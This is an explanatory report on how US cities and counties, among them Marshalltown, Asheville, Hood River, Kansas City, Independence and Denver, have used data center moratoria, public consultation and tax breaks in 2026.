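The council usually meets on the second and fourth Mondays, so the main ordinance's third reading could take place on December 14. If it passes, the new rules could be in force about five weeks before the pause ends. A late amendment could use up most of that time if the council had to restart the readings. Pieri argued on November 23 that the council shouldn't have been on a second reading, because City Attorney Steve Leidinger had indicated two weeks earlier that the changes were substantial enough to start again. If the council restarted on December 14, the second and third readings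 would fall on December 28 and January 11. If it canceled the meeting between Christmas and New Year, the last reading would slip to January 25, three days after the pause ends. Council members who want stronger rules on noise or decommissioning therefore have a reason to pass this version first and amend it later.

### Marshall County's separate pause

Marshall County prepared its own six-month pause for the land outside the city limits. The county's zoning commission recommended it 3-0 on August 27, according to *Marshall County Zoning Commission unanimously recommends six-month data center moratorium* (Maharry, 2026). In September, the county's board of supervisors agreed to consider a resolution on September 23. The pause would last until March 23, 2027, with a possible 60-day extension. It would cover new cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers, but not the two mines already operating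 in the county.

County Attorney Jordan Gaffney recommended a resolution because it needs only one vote and takes effect immediately. The city's lawyers had insisted on an ordinance. *Supervisors discuss six-month data center moratorium* (Maharry, 2026) reports that Gaffney had seen Iowa communities use both and didn't think the choice would affect enforcement. An ordinance is safer if a developer sues, but choosing one left Marshalltown without an enforceable pause for more than six weeks. No developer had contacted the county, so it could have taken the time to pass an ordinance.

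The county's schedule is less rushed than the city's. Its zoning commission plans to discuss a draft ordinance on January 19 and vote on February 16. The supervisors would then have five weeks to pass it before the pause ends, or about three months with the extension.

Even so, the county's pause offers limited protection to the people most worried about a nearby project. Hall said that the developers interested in land outside the city would seek to have it annexed. Once the city annexes a site, city rules apply. If both pauses end on their current dates, developers could apply in the city 60 days before they could apply in the county. Ender and the county's zoning administrator have been coordinating their rules, which should give developers less reason to prefer one over the other. Linn County has the same problem. Its supervisors adopted a data center code in 2026, but The Gazette (2026)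 notes that it doesn't apply inside cities.

Much of the concern is about Shady Oaks Road, just outside Marshalltown, where developers have been looking at land. Zach Hamilton, who lives there, told the council that a data center could surround him and 12 neighbors. Annexation could also bring higher taxes and end his right to keep livestock. The city's pause doesn't stop annexation, because Ender doesn't consider annexation an approval of a data center. The council would have to vote on any annexation, so residents could raise objections with elected officials before a project reaches the Board of Adjustment. County supervisors can pass a resolution for or against an annexation, but if every owner of the land consents, only the city has to approve it.

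## Public consultation during a pause: Asheville and the Columbia Gorge

Asheville, North Carolina, began asking residents about its future data center rules in November 2026, five months into a one-year pause. That month Hood River, a small Oregon city in the Columbia River Gorge, renewed a pause it had adopted in April. Neither city had received a data center application when it adopted its pause, so officials could consult residents without a developer waiting for an answer. But state law and the cities' timetables limit how much influence residents can have.

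### How officials gather views

Public hearings are the only consultation method that state laws usually require. Speakers often get only a few minutes each (three in Hood River), and staff summarize the comments for the council. After Charlotte's hearing on May 26, a staff presentation from the City of Charlotte (2026) reported that most speakers wanted a moratorium. It listed their concerns, including water, energy, noise and urban heat.

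Hearings tend to come just before a vote, after staff have written the text. Cities that want advice earlier use surveys, advisory groups and technical studies. Charlotte planned a task force with seven meetings, a ranking survey and six public meetings (City of Charlotte, *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community*, 2026). This was a tight schedule for a 150-day pause, and by October the council was considering an extension of up to 11 months. Turner (2026) reports in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* that residents asked for the extension, while workers wanted the ban lifted.

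Minneapolis commissioned research on other cities' rules and on how data centers affect taxes, the environment and the power grid. The council adopted a zoning ordinance on November 12, but the mayor vetoed it and the council let the veto stand. The City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* lists a December 14 hearing on a replacement, with a council vote expected on December 17. If the city's six-month pause runs from the council's June 25 vote, it ends about a week after the expected vote.

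Some consultations aren't meant to produce a decision. In Statesboro, Georgia, a Georgia Southern University institute held roundtables where residents weighed the options for data centers. The Statesboro Herald's *IVEC's forums on data centers won't decide issue, but promote thoughtful conversation* reports that any decisions participants made were only for themselves.

Residents have the most legal influence while a council is writing its rules. The council can choose a stricter noise limit because residents want one, as long as the limit serves a legitimate purpose. Once the rules are in force, permitting bodies such as Marshalltown's Board of Adjustment have to apply them, no matter how many people object.

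A council may also have ruled out what residents want before it hears from them. Columbus, Ohio, held a hearing on proposed regulations in July, and more than a dozen people criticized them, many calling for a moratorium. Council member Christopher Wyche had already told reporters that the city wasn't proposing one (WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026)). The speakers could still have influenced the regulations, but they probably couldn't have persuaded the city to adopt a pause instead.

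### Asheville's one-year pause

Asheville's council unanimously adopted its pause on June 23, 2026, effective immediately. The main reason was that the city's development code, like many others, didn't define data centers. Staff also cited noise, heat, and strain on power and water systems.

The pause covers new development and changes of use that fall under federal industry code 518210 (data processing and hosting) or that work in the same way. Council member Kim Roney had staff confirm that this includes cryptocurrency mining. A hospital or office can still install a server room for its own use, and projects with vested rights can proceed. According to Asheville City Council's *Minutes for June 23, 2026, City Council Meeting* (2026), City Attorney Brad Branham advised limiting the pause to one year because the Supreme Court has been skeptical of longer moratoria.

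The public hearing that evening lasted 17 minutes. Five people supported the pause, and one thought a year was a long time to stop negotiating for money and community benefits. BPR's *Asheville moves $19M toward Helene home repair and issues data center moratorium* (2026), a local public radio report, compares the plan to the city's 2019 pause on hotels. During that pause the city wrote permanent rules for new hotels, which set public benefit requirements and created a special zoning district.

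The minutes of Asheville's data center item don't mention Hurricane Helene, which left the city without drinkable tap water for 53 days in 2024. Later in the same meeting, staff described a $260 million federal grant application to make the water system more resilient. Because the city is still looking for that money, it has good reason to ask how a large data center's heavy water use would affect supply in an emergency. The study could cover this even though the June debate didn't.

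Council members added other topics. Roney asked for measurements of low-frequency noise, including infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. Marshalltown dropped its limits on low-frequency noise from a later draft, so an early request for baseline measurements could be useful. 828newsNOW, a local news site, reports that planning director Stephanie Dahl agreed to include noise, infrasound, heat and grid demand in the study.

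### What Asheville is asking residents

Myers (2026), in *Asheville seeks public feedback on potential data center restrictions*, reported the city's call for comments on November 17. The consultation includes a comment box on the city's website, an online survey scheduled to open on November 30, and virtual information sessions on December 1 and 9. Through the comment box, the city is asking for "questions, comments and concerns" rather than opinions on a draft, because it had planned to write its draft rules only toward the end of the year. Staff intend to publish a summary of the responses after the second session, so turnout figures should be available then.

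Consulting residents before drafting rules lets them raise problems that staff haven't thought of, but residents can't yet object to a particular setback or decibel limit. They can do that from February 3, 2027, when the Planning and Zoning Commission is due to review the draft, and again when the draft reaches the council.

City staff have already settled the outline of Asheville's data center rules. According to the city's *Data Centers Study*, the rules will define data centers, restrict where they can go, and set enforceable standards for noise, water and energy. Residents can influence the details, but a complete ban is unlikely. Council member Sage Turner said she didn't see large data centers as "the right fit for us," but acknowledged that North Carolina law limits a city's power to prohibit a land use outright.

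Asheville has no data center applications, but its timetable is tight. The survey was due to open 160 days into the pause, leaving staff about a month to use the answers in a draft by the end of the year. The city expects the council to consider the rules in "summer 2027," but the pause ends in June. Unless the council votes in the first days of summer, Asheville will need an extension. North Carolina requires new facts for an extension, as well as progress on the promised work.

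### Who acted in the Columbia Gorge

Congress created the Columbia River Gorge National Scenic Area in 1986. It covers about 292,500 acres along the river in Oregon and Washington. The two states run the Columbia River Gorge Commission, which writes the area's land use plan with the US Forest Service. Counties apply the plan through their own ordinances. The federal law bans industrial development in the Scenic Area except in 13 designated urban areas, where ordinary local zoning applies. A large data center would probably count as industrial.

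The pauses came from local governments, not the commission. Hood River is in an urban area, so Scenic Area rules wouldn't keep a data center out of the city. Columbia Gorge News reported that council member Doug Stepina requested a pause there, citing environmental effects and overstated job numbers. On April 27, the council unanimously approved a pause ending December 31 while the city updated its development code, which planning director Dustin Nilsen suggested was outdated.

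Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development* reports that a standard data center needs about 40 acres and that no commercial or industrial parcel in Hood River could hold one. Council member Anna Cavaleri voted to have the resolution drafted but called it "a solution looking for a problem." Walker's *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* describes the renewed resolution as largely symbolic. A smaller data center could still fit, so the new code should define data centers as a land use.

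Two Washington counties in the Gorge reached opposite decisions. Skamania County's commissioners unanimously passed a moratorium on August 18 after eight people spoke for it (Walker and Zeigenfuss, *Skamania County Board of Commissioners pass data center moratorium*). In Klickitat County, about 150 people attended a workshop on September 3, but the moratorium failed (Nichols, *Data center moratorium fails during Klickitat County Commissioners meeting despite public support*). Its commissioners were still considering data center rules in late October (Renly, *Commissioners still pondering data center rules*). Klickitat's decision matters more for land use because most of the county lies outside the Scenic Area and is not covered by its federal ban on industry.

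### Oregon and Washington moratorium law

Oregon requires consultation before a moratorium starts. A city must notify the state's land use department at least 45 days before the final hearing, hold that hearing and adopt written findings. If public facilities such as water or sewers aren't running short, the city has to show a "compelling need," including that its existing rules can't prevent irrevocable harm. Such a moratorium can last 120 days. The city can extend it by up to six months at a time if the problem continues and the city is making reasonable progress.

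A city that is short of public facilities can keep a moratorium in place longer. Within 60 days, it must adopt a plan to fix the shortage. The moratorium can then run for six months, with up to three six-month extensions. Woodburn, south of Portland, might qualify. Its officials doubt that the city could supply the water data centers often need, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

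Hillsboro, a center of Oregon's chip industry, paused new and expanded data centers and battery storage for the maximum 120 days. The pause began on July 27 and was due to end on November 24. The city promised to use the four months for research, public input and advice from technical experts (City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro*). The council was scheduled to vote on November 17 on an extension of up to six months (The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026)).

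*Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026) calls Hillsboro the first Oregon city to enact such a pause, but Hood River acted three months earlier. Hood River's resolution may not have been enforceable. It was to last 248 days, more than twice the limit for a moratorium based on compelling need, and the council seems to have adopted it within a few weeks of Stepina's request, too soon to have given the required 45 days' notice. A developer could have challenged it before the state's Land Use Board of Appeals, but none had applied to build.

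Washington lets a local government adopt a moratorium before holding a public hearing, as long as it holds one within 60 days. The moratorium can last six months, or a year if the government has a work plan for studies, and each six-month renewal requires another hearing and findings. In June, three Spokane council members introduced an emergency ordinance to impose an immediate one-year pause and set a public hearing (Spokane City Council, *Council Members Introduce An Ordinance Imposing Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

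Washington's approach makes sense given its early vesting rule, because 45 days' notice would give developers that long to file applications. The disadvantage is that residents and landowners speak only after the council has made its decision, which few councils will reverse so soon.

### Google's water use in The Dalles

The Dalles, about 20 miles east of Hood River, is also in an urban area, and Google opened a data center there in 2006. In 2021 the company wanted to build two more and negotiated a water agreement with the city. The Oregonian asked the city how much water Google already used. The city refused to say, calling the figure a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered the city to release the records, the city sued the newspaper to keep them private. Google paid the city's legal costs.

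The council approved the water agreement unanimously in November 2021, while that lawsuit was under way. Under the agreement, Google would pay about $28.5 million for water system improvements and transfer groundwater rights to the city. Those terms may well have been good for The Dalles, but residents had to comment on a deal for more water without knowing how much the existing data centers used.

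The city settled in December 2022 and released the records. Google had used 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29 percent of the city's total, and its use had nearly tripled in five years. That comes to about 970,000 gallons a day, roughly what 3,300 households use.

A council that wants useful comments on water should require developers to disclose their expected water use before the hearing and existing operators to report their actual use. Asheville and Hood River can write these requirements into their new codes before any developer asks for secrecy.

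### Who takes part

| Place | Who took part | What officials asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asheville | Six speakers in June; anyone who answers the online survey or joins a session | Whether to pause in June; concerns about data centers since November | One-year pause; draft rules expected around the end of 2026 |
| Hood River | Council members, one of whom requested the pause | Whether to pause during the code update | Pause adopted in April and renewed in November |
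| Skamania County | Eight speakers in favor | Whether to pause | Pause adopted |
| Klickitat County | About 150 people at a workshop | How to handle data centers | Pause rejected; rules still under discussion in late October |

People who attend hearings need a free morning or evening and usually care a lot about the outcome, so they aren't a random sample of residents. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of Massachusetts meetings about new housing. They found that speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners, and that they overwhelmingly opposed the housing.

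An open online survey has the same problem, even with many more responses. About 6,000 people answered one in Johnson City, Tennessee, and around 86 percent were extremely concerned about a possible data center, according to Electric 94.9's *Johnson City releases results of public survey on data centers* (2026). If only 40 percent of residents were extremely concerned but they were nine times as likely as everyone else to respond, the survey would still show 86 percent (0.4 × 9 ÷ (0.4 × 9 + 0.6)). A random sample of 400 residents would have a margin of error of about five percentage points and would be more informative if most of the people contacted responded.

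Polls show that most Americans now oppose having a data center nearby, which suggests that hearings reflect the direction of public opinion. Hearings are less reliable for judging how strongly the average resident feels or which conditions would make a data center acceptable. Officials can learn more from what speakers know, such as where a shallow well is or how far a hum carries at night, than from counting them. In the Gorge, Skamania County unanimously approved a moratorium after eight people spoke, while Klickitat County did not adopt one despite a crowd of 150.

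## Kansas City: from tax breaks to a proposed pause

In November 2026, Mayor Quinton Lucas said he wanted Kansas City, Missouri, to pause all new large data centers. Sixteen months earlier, the city's port authority had approved up to $10 billion in bonds for a Google data center campus that will pay a quarter of its normal property taxes for 25 years. Google is still building it. Officials on both sides of the state line have turned against further projects, and voters in neighboring Independence have removed three council members who backed a data center.

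### How a bond becomes a tax break

The Port Authority of Kansas City (Port KC) is a public agency that offers tax breaks to developers. According to Port KC's *2026 03 23 Board Meeting Packet* (2026), it issues a bond, takes title to a project and leases it back to the developer, who pays for the project by buying the bond. The developer is in effect both tenant and lender, so no public money goes into the building.

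The arrangement transfers ownership of the property to Port KC because government agencies don't pay property tax. The developer instead makes "payments in lieu of taxes," which KCUR's *Port KC punts Country Club Plaza tax break vote after pushback* (2025) describes as a custom, reduced tax rate. Schools, libraries and other local bodies share these payments as they would have shared the tax.

Port KC's board considered the bonds for "Project Mica" on July 28, 2025, according to its *2025 07 28 Board of Commissioners Agenda* (2025). The campus covers about 500 acres in the Northland, the part of the city north of the Missouri River. Axios' *Port KC approves $10B data hub funding* (2025) reports that Port KC chief executive Jon Stephens said $1 billion would pay for construction and $9 billion for internal systems and upgrades. Google didn't confirm the project was its own until February 2026.

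To illustrate what the waiver costs, suppose the campus's land and buildings have an assessed value of $100 million and the combined local tax rate is $8 per $100 of assessed value. The full tax would be $8 million a year. With 75 percent waived, Google would pay $2 million and local bodies would forgo $6 million a year, or $150 million over 25 years if nothing else changed. The assumed rate is close to the $7.89 that *Facts & Sources*, a page by opponents of a different Port KC deal, gives for the Jackson County part of the city. Google's site is in Clay County, where the rate may differ.

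Google also paid $1.75 million upfront for workforce programs, with $1.5 million going to the Smithville School District and $250,000 to the Northland Career Center. In Kansas City's main school district, schools get about 61 percent of property tax. At that share, schools in the illustration would forgo nearly $3.7 million a year, more than twice the one-time payment to the Smithville district.

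Supporters of these deals compare the payments with what the land produced before. Horsley (2021) reported on an earlier technology park whose site generated only about $20,000 a year in property tax. Its backers expected $1.8 billion in payments over 37 years, and three school superintendents strongly endorsed it. The comparison is a good argument if the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In the illustration, local bodies gain almost $2 million a year if Google came because of the waiver, but lose $6 million a year if it would have come anyway.

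Data Center Dynamics' *Officials grant data center project in Kansas City tax breaks* describes the 75 percent waiver as applying to real property (land and buildings). Missouri taxes business equipment separately, as personal property, so the waiver's full cost also depends on the tax Google pays on its computers, which could matter more than the tax on its buildings.

Both states also give data centers sales tax breaks. Missouri has exempted their equipment and electricity since 2015, and Kansas has offered its largest projects 20 years of breaks since 2025. Without the exemption, Missouri would collect about $42 million on $1 billion of equipment at its state rate of 4.225 percent, before any local sales tax. Data centers replace their computers every few years, and the exemption applies each time.

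Port KC also backed other data centers, including one larger than Project Mica. According to Port KC, its board had earlier voted to provide up to $25 billion in bonds over 35 years for a Google campus in Clay County. A month after approving Mica, the board approved up to $100 billion for Project Kestrel, a six-building campus whose developer must repay the bonds within 35 years, as Axios' *Kansas City's largest data center project gets $100B green light* (2025) reports. Kestrel is one of the largest private investments ever proposed in the region, but Ingram's, a local business magazine, put its expected new tax revenue at just over $110 million for the whole period, or about $3 million a year.

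According to KCUR, critics said developers were using Port KC to avoid a political fight over incentives at City Hall, but Stephens disputed that. He also told KSHB that taxpayers don't back the bonds (*"We need jobs, not promises"*). He is right, but the lower tax payments still cost schools and other public services money.

### The retreat from data centers in 2026

On January 15, 2026, Kansas City's council unanimously ended by-right development of data centers in most of the city, which already had about 30, according to Construction Owners' *Kansas City Tightens Zoning Rules for Data Centers* (2026). Large data centers now need the council's approval. KCUR (2026) reports that manufacturing districts and districts that require a master plan still permit data centers, but with noise limits and minimum distances from the property line. Justin Murray, an architect who designs data centers,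 objected that the rules would push developers elsewhere without reducing demand.

Dozens of residents had already spoken at a committee meeting on the zoning change, and hundreds had called on Lucas to delay data center development, according to KSHB. On the day of the zoning vote, the council passed a moratorium on detention centers but not one on data centers. Lucas had introduced the five-year detention ban after reports that the city might get a facility for up to 10,000 people, according to the city's *Kansas City Passes Moratorium on Non-Municipal Detention Facilities* (2026).

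Two weeks later, the council ordered a study of data centers instead. It adopted Resolution 260075, directing the city manager to review the city's code and incentive policies and evaluate how data centers affect the environment, utility rates and economic growth, according to tldrgov (2026).

Jackson County, which includes much of Kansas City, went further when its legislature passed a 180-day pause on data centers and battery storage on June 22. During the pause, county staff would review land use rules and recommend changes (Ingram's). The Beacon reports that the sponsor had proposed 120 days in April and that legislators debated the length before choosing 180.

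The proposal applied only to unincorporated land, according to Government Technology's *County Near Kansas City Considers Data Center Zoning Change*, so it excluded the parts of the county inside Kansas City and Independence. It also couldn't have affected Google's new campus, which is in another county. If the 180 days began with the vote, the pause ends around December 19.

In July, Kansas City's council considered another alternative to a pause, council member Nathan Willett's proposal for a Data Center Transparency Task Force to recommend policies on utility rates, community benefits and public engagement. A committee postponed the proposal until August 11, according to UMKC Center for Neighborhoods' *This Week at City Hall* (2026).

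The city's clearest refusal was of a 384-foot data center that a Miami developer, Revitalization Unlimited, wanted to build on the site of a historic building in Quality Hill, a downtown neighborhood. The City Plan Commission unanimously blocked it on August 5 (Flores, 2026, *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center*), and the council unanimously rejected it on November 12 (Keegan, 2026, *Kansas City denies downtown data center*). The city had received 475 letters against the 20-story tower and none in favor.

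Because this project would have replaced a historic building, council members could oppose it without opposing data centers in general. Their vote is therefore weak evidence of how they would vote on a large campus on industrial land in the Northland.

Port KC has changed its position too. Stephens said the agency wasn't "currently considering any data center projects" and supported a measured approach, adding that "public opinion is very important" (Higginbotham, 2026, *KC leaders who courted data centers now want to slow them down*). His statement doesn't stop the board from considering a new project next year, and it leaves the existing deals in place.

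Lucas said a pause would let the city do "a good deal more research and community engagement." It isn't clear whether anyone has introduced an ordinance to create one. In November he said only that he wanted a pause, and neither the council's January resolution nor Willett's proposal would stop any applications. A numbered ordinance on the council's docket, like the one Lucas introduced for detention centers, would confirm that a pause is under way. Until the council passes one, developers can still apply under the January rules.

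### Independence and the Nebius campus

Independence, a city just east of Kansas City, approved a much larger tax break than Google's, and the political reaction was much stronger. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based technology company, wanted to build an AI data center campus on about 400 acres there. The proposal offered a 90 percent tax abatement for 20 years on up to $150.6 billion of investment in land, buildings and equipment. KCUR (2026) valued the tax break at $6.26 billion.

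If $6.26 billion is 90 percent of the normal tax, Nebius would still pay about $700 million over the 20 years, or $35 million a year. These figures assume an investment close to the $150.6 billion maximum. With a smaller campus, Nebius would receive a smaller tax break and pay less to the city, schools and other local bodies.

Opponents thought the city was moving too fast. Their Facebook group, Stop the AI Data Center in Independence, grew to nearly 2,500 members within weeks. The council still voted 5-2 on March 2, 2026, to approve the bonds that provide the tax break, according to Ingram's (2026).

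Residents also tried to put the deal to a public vote. After the city denied their petition, three of them sued. KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Independence compared the tax abatement to a contract for trash pickup. The comparison matters because Missouri courts generally let voters petition over legislation but not over administrative decisions such as service contracts. By late March the residents had about two-thirds of the signatures they needed. Nebius broke ground in May.

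Voters instead removed two council members who had supported the project and later recalled a third, so three of the five members who approved the tax breaks had lost their seats by early September. The deal remained in place. A new council can change the rules for later projects much more easily than it can cancel a tax agreement that a company has relied on to start building.

The new rules began with a proposal by council member Brice Stewart. At a study session on June 22, he asked for a 180-day pause so that staff could consider making data centers a special use requiring council approval, according to Govly's *Study Session 6/22/26* (2026). The existing code allowed them by right. The council unanimously adopted the pause by resolution on July 6. Opponents wished it had gone further, according to Palmer's *‘A good start’* (2026).

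Independence's pause covers permits, licenses and applications for new data centers and battery storage, but exempts projects already submitted or approved. The main exempt project is the Nebius campus, named in the City of Independence's *City Council Approves Temporary Moratorium*. The city told residents in its *Data Center BESS Moratorium FAQs* (2026) that the pause was "not a ban."

Independence used its pause to write permanent rules. The council approved new zoning for data centers and battery storage on October 5, according to *Amid moratorium, Independence passes new rules for data center, battery storage zoning* (Palmer, 2026). That was 91 days after it adopted the pause and about halfway through it, whereas Marshalltown needed an extension.

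Under the new rules, data centers with an electrical load above 5 MW count as "major" and need the council's approval. The vote was 6-0, and the rules don't affect Nebius, according to a KCTV5 report quoted by the local blog Tony's Kansas City in *Independence Passes Data Center Crackdown* (2026). The threshold is a tenth of the 50 MW that Lakeland chose for its pause, so the rules cover many data centers well below hyperscale.

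A council vote lets residents hold someone responsible for a decision, which they can't do when staff approve a by-right project. But it wouldn't necessarily have stopped Nebius, since five of the seven members of the old council voted for its tax breaks. The rule's effect will depend on who is on the council when the next developer applies.

### Arguments over a citywide pause

Cindy Holscher, the governor-elect of Kansas, has also changed her mind. As a state senator from Overland Park, a suburb of Kansas City, she voted for the state's data center tax break. She now regrets that vote and supports a temporary ban. Her position can't stop anything in Missouri, but Kansas City's suburbs extend well into Kansas, and a pause in one state could send developers across the line. (Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants a national pause, which would remove that option.)

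KC Data Center Watchdog, a local activist group, wants Kansas City to ban data centers altogether. It argues that the city is "surrendering millions in tax revenue to corporations." That is a better argument for ending tax breaks than for a ban. Without the breaks, any developer who still came would pay the full tax. A ban would bring in no tax from new projects, though it would prevent the noise and other local effects that tax revenue doesn't fix.

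Ralph Oropeza, business manager of the Greater Kansas City Building and Construction Trades Council, says the council "will oppose any moratorium" and that pauses lead to lost apprenticeships. Construction workers have a lot to lose. Google's data center projects typically support about 1,200 construction jobs at their peak, and Port KC has used its deals to set conditions that unions like. Its July 2025 agenda included an apprenticeship requirement for bond-financed projects. In March 2026 its staff proposed making developers pay the state's prevailing hourly wages on data centers costing more than $3 million, which state law doesn't require for projects financed this way.

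Evergy, the area's main electric company, also opposes pauses. Chuck Caisley, its chief customer officer, says temporary bans "aren't the best tool" and thinks communities should ask developers for benefits such as school funding. Evergy has more than 200 applications for power from data centers across Kansas and Missouri. Far fewer projects will almost certainly be finished, because developers often ask about power at several sites before choosing one. Evergy has a commercial interest in serving data centers, although its contracts require minimum payments meant to protect other customers.

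Caisley's advice is reasonable if a city knows what its approval is worth. Kansas City's deal with Google was a poor one, at least if Google would have come without the tax break. The $1.75 million Google paid upfront is less than a third of one year's forgone tax in the illustration. A short pause could help the city work out what to ask for, but only if the council and Port KC coordinated their demands. Otherwise the council could spend months drawing up a list of community benefits while Port KC negotiated a tax break that required none of them.

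A study might also weaken some of the arguments against data centers. Kansas City's water system can treat up to 240 million gallons a day and produces about 100 to 120 million, according to Axios' *Google confirms $10B Project Mica in KC* (2026). The city has much more spare water than The Dalles or Marshalltown, although a large site could still need new pipes. Power may be a harder question, since Google's new campus could need 500 MW at full capacity, and project materials mention substations supplying nearly 700 MW.

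### What has stopped and what is still under construction

| Project or area | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google's new Northland campus (Project Mica) | Under construction, with its tax waiver in place |
| Nebius, Independence | Under construction since May, exempt from the pause and the new rules |
| Project Kestrel | Port KC approved bonds in August 2025; developer planned to start building in 2026 |
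| Downtown tower, Kansas City | Council rejected it on November 12 |
| New data centers in unincorporated Jackson County | Paused until about December 19 |
| New data centers in Independence | Paused until about January 2; council approval required above 5 MW |
| New large data centers in Kansas City | Still possible with council approval |
| New Port KC tax deals for data centers | None under consideration |

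The two campuses under construction together cover about 900 acres. Officials have stopped only one named project in the table, a downtown tower. The pauses may have discouraged other developers from applying, but nobody can count how many.

Google was also building its earlier campus, near the Worlds of Fun amusement park, when it confirmed Project Mica in February, according to Construction Owners' *Google Confirms Second KC Data Center*. Meta's data center in the city was already operating. Outside Kansas City, Liberty approved $200 million in tax breaks for a data center by the developer Metrobloks in March, the month of the Nebius vote.

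Lucas' proposal could still affect Google if the council writes it broadly. Google plans to build Project Mica's five buildings in phases. A pause limited to new campuses would let the company finish all five. A pause on every new data center building could delay any that don't yet have permits, but Google would probably argue that the earlier approvals cover the whole campus. The 75 percent tax waiver would remain under either version, because a pause on permits doesn't change Port KC's agreement with the company.

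## Colorado: pauses in some cities, tax breaks in others

Colorado's legislature failed in May 2026 to pass any statewide rules for data centers, so cities and counties made their own. That summer, CoreSite and Flexential were building data centers of similar size about 25 miles apart in the Denver area. Denver responded to CoreSite's project by pausing all new data centers for a year, while Douglas County, to the south, gave Flexential a tax rebate worth an estimated $19 million for its project.

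### Where the pauses are

Denver's pause runs until May 21, 2027. Larimer County, which includes Fort Collins, adopted a 30-day pause on January 27, according to *Colorado Moratoria*, a page of Bommarito's inventory. The commissioners have since extended it twice, for a total of nearly 13 months, although the county says nobody had applied to build on a specific site. The pause doesn't apply inside the county's cities.

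By late November, Aurora, Broomfield, Woodland Park and Lochbuie also had pauses, as did Jefferson and Boulder counties. Wilson (2026), in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*, reports that the closest thing to a data center definition in Jefferson County's zoning policy is almost 50 years old. Broomfield's pause applies only to data centers of 10 MW or more. Fort Lupton's proposed pause, with a 5 MW threshold, still needed a second reading in October, according to The NoCo Herald's *Fort Lupton advances pause on 5-megawatt-plus data-center applications* (2026).

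| Place | Date in 2026 | Length or value | Project | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | May 18 | One year | CoreSite campus | Unanimous | Time to write data center rules |
| Larimer County | January 27, last extended July 13 | Until February 25, 2027 | No site-specific applications | Approved | Time to write land use rules |
| Jefferson County | Extended May 19 | Until March 2027 | None named | Approved | No clear definition in zoning policy |
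| Woodland Park | July | 18 months | None named | Approved | Avoiding rules that catch ordinary server rooms |
| Lochbuie | July | Five years | None named | Approved | Time for residents to be heard |
| Aurora | November 23 | Until September 2027 | Vantage's Trident | Approved after three rejections | Time to adopt standards, in the August proposal |
| Douglas County | August 11 | Rebate of about $19 million over 35 years | Flexential, Parker | 3-0 | Commissioners dislike taxing business equipment |

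Lochbuie's five-year pause is the longest in the state and almost twice as long as the 32-month one at Lake Tahoe. A small town doesn't need that long to hear from its residents, so a developer could reasonably argue that the pause is a ban.

Sources disagree about whether Weld County, which surrounds Fort Lupton, has a pause. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* counts it among the counties that do. But in April the county's commissioners decided to allow data centers below 50 MW in industrial areas, and Wilson describes the county as permitting them. Axios reports that the county has repeatedly ordered the company Global AI to stop unauthorized construction near Windsor on what could become Colorado's largest data center.

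### What Denver is trying to fix

Denver's zoning code had no category for data centers. The city approved CoreSite's first building, which covers 180,000 square feet, as a "wholesale trade or storage" facility, according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026). A warehouse of that size uses little electricity, but CoreSite's building would use enough for nearly 20,000 homes, Plautz (2026) reports in *The data center debate comes to Denver*. That works out to an average of about 24 MW.

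Most of Denver's data centers are much smaller than CoreSite's campus, which the company said in 2024 would have 600,000 square feet when complete. Of the 46 data centers the city counted in March, only five filled an entire building, and the largest of those had 188,000 square feet.

The pause exempts permitted projects, so the first building on that campus can go ahead. However, Bhakta (2026), in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*, reports that CoreSite can't proceed with two more it had planned there. Axios reported in March that the pause wouldn't stop later phases, but Bhakta's account fits the adopted ordinance better, because the city hadn't issued permits for those phases in March. If the 2024 plan still holds, the pause is delaying about 70 percent of the campus.

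Denver city staff are drafting rules on energy and water use, noise, and siting. Siting matters most in Elyria-Swansea, the historically disadvantaged neighborhood where CoreSite is building, because the old code allowed data centers wherever it allowed warehouses. The city has much less control over its electric utility, Xcel Energy, than over siting.

Denver had considered a tax break for CoreSite two years earlier. Data Center Dynamics' *CoreSite seeks tax agreement for Denver data center* describes a proposed 15-year agreement under which the city would refund half the project's sales and use tax, up to $9 million. CoreSite expected to create up to 75 jobs, so the full $9 million refund would have cost at least $120,000 per job.

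### $19 million for 16 jobs in Parker

Douglas County's rebate covers the business personal property tax, which a company pays every year on its equipment, including computers. The county will refund its share for 35 years. Flexential still pays the equipment tax to the town of Parker and the schools, and it gets no reduction in the tax on its land and building, according to KOAA's *Douglas County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center* (2026). The rebate is much narrower than Kansas City's bond deal with Google, which also reduces payments to schools.

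The 249,000-square-foot building will cost $192 million to construct and have a capacity of 22.5 MW, according to Connect CRE's *250K-SF Denver-Area Data Center to Open Early Next Year*. Flexential confirmed that the building would create 16 jobs. The rebate therefore costs about $1.19 million per permanent job, or $34,000 per job per year. If the payments are equal each year, their present value is about $400,000 per job at a discount rate of 8 percent. Joe Lugo, a Parker resident, compared the deal with a tax break of around $3 million for a King Soopers supermarket with 250 jobs, or about $12,000 per job.

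Almost any data center subsidy looks very expensive per job, because data centers employ so few people. Tax revenue is the better reason to host one, but the county is giving up its tax on the computers, which could be worth more than the building.

The commissioners defended the rebate by arguing that the tax itself is bad. Kevin Van Winkle pointed out that a company pays sales tax when it buys a chair and then pays tax on the same chair every year. George Teal said he would vote for the same rebate for any business that asked, whatever its size. That is a fair answer to the charge of favoritism, but a county that gives every applicant the full rebate can't use it to negotiate. Flexential's building was already under construction when the county voted, so the rebate could have influenced the company's choice of Parker only if Flexential had counted on getting it.

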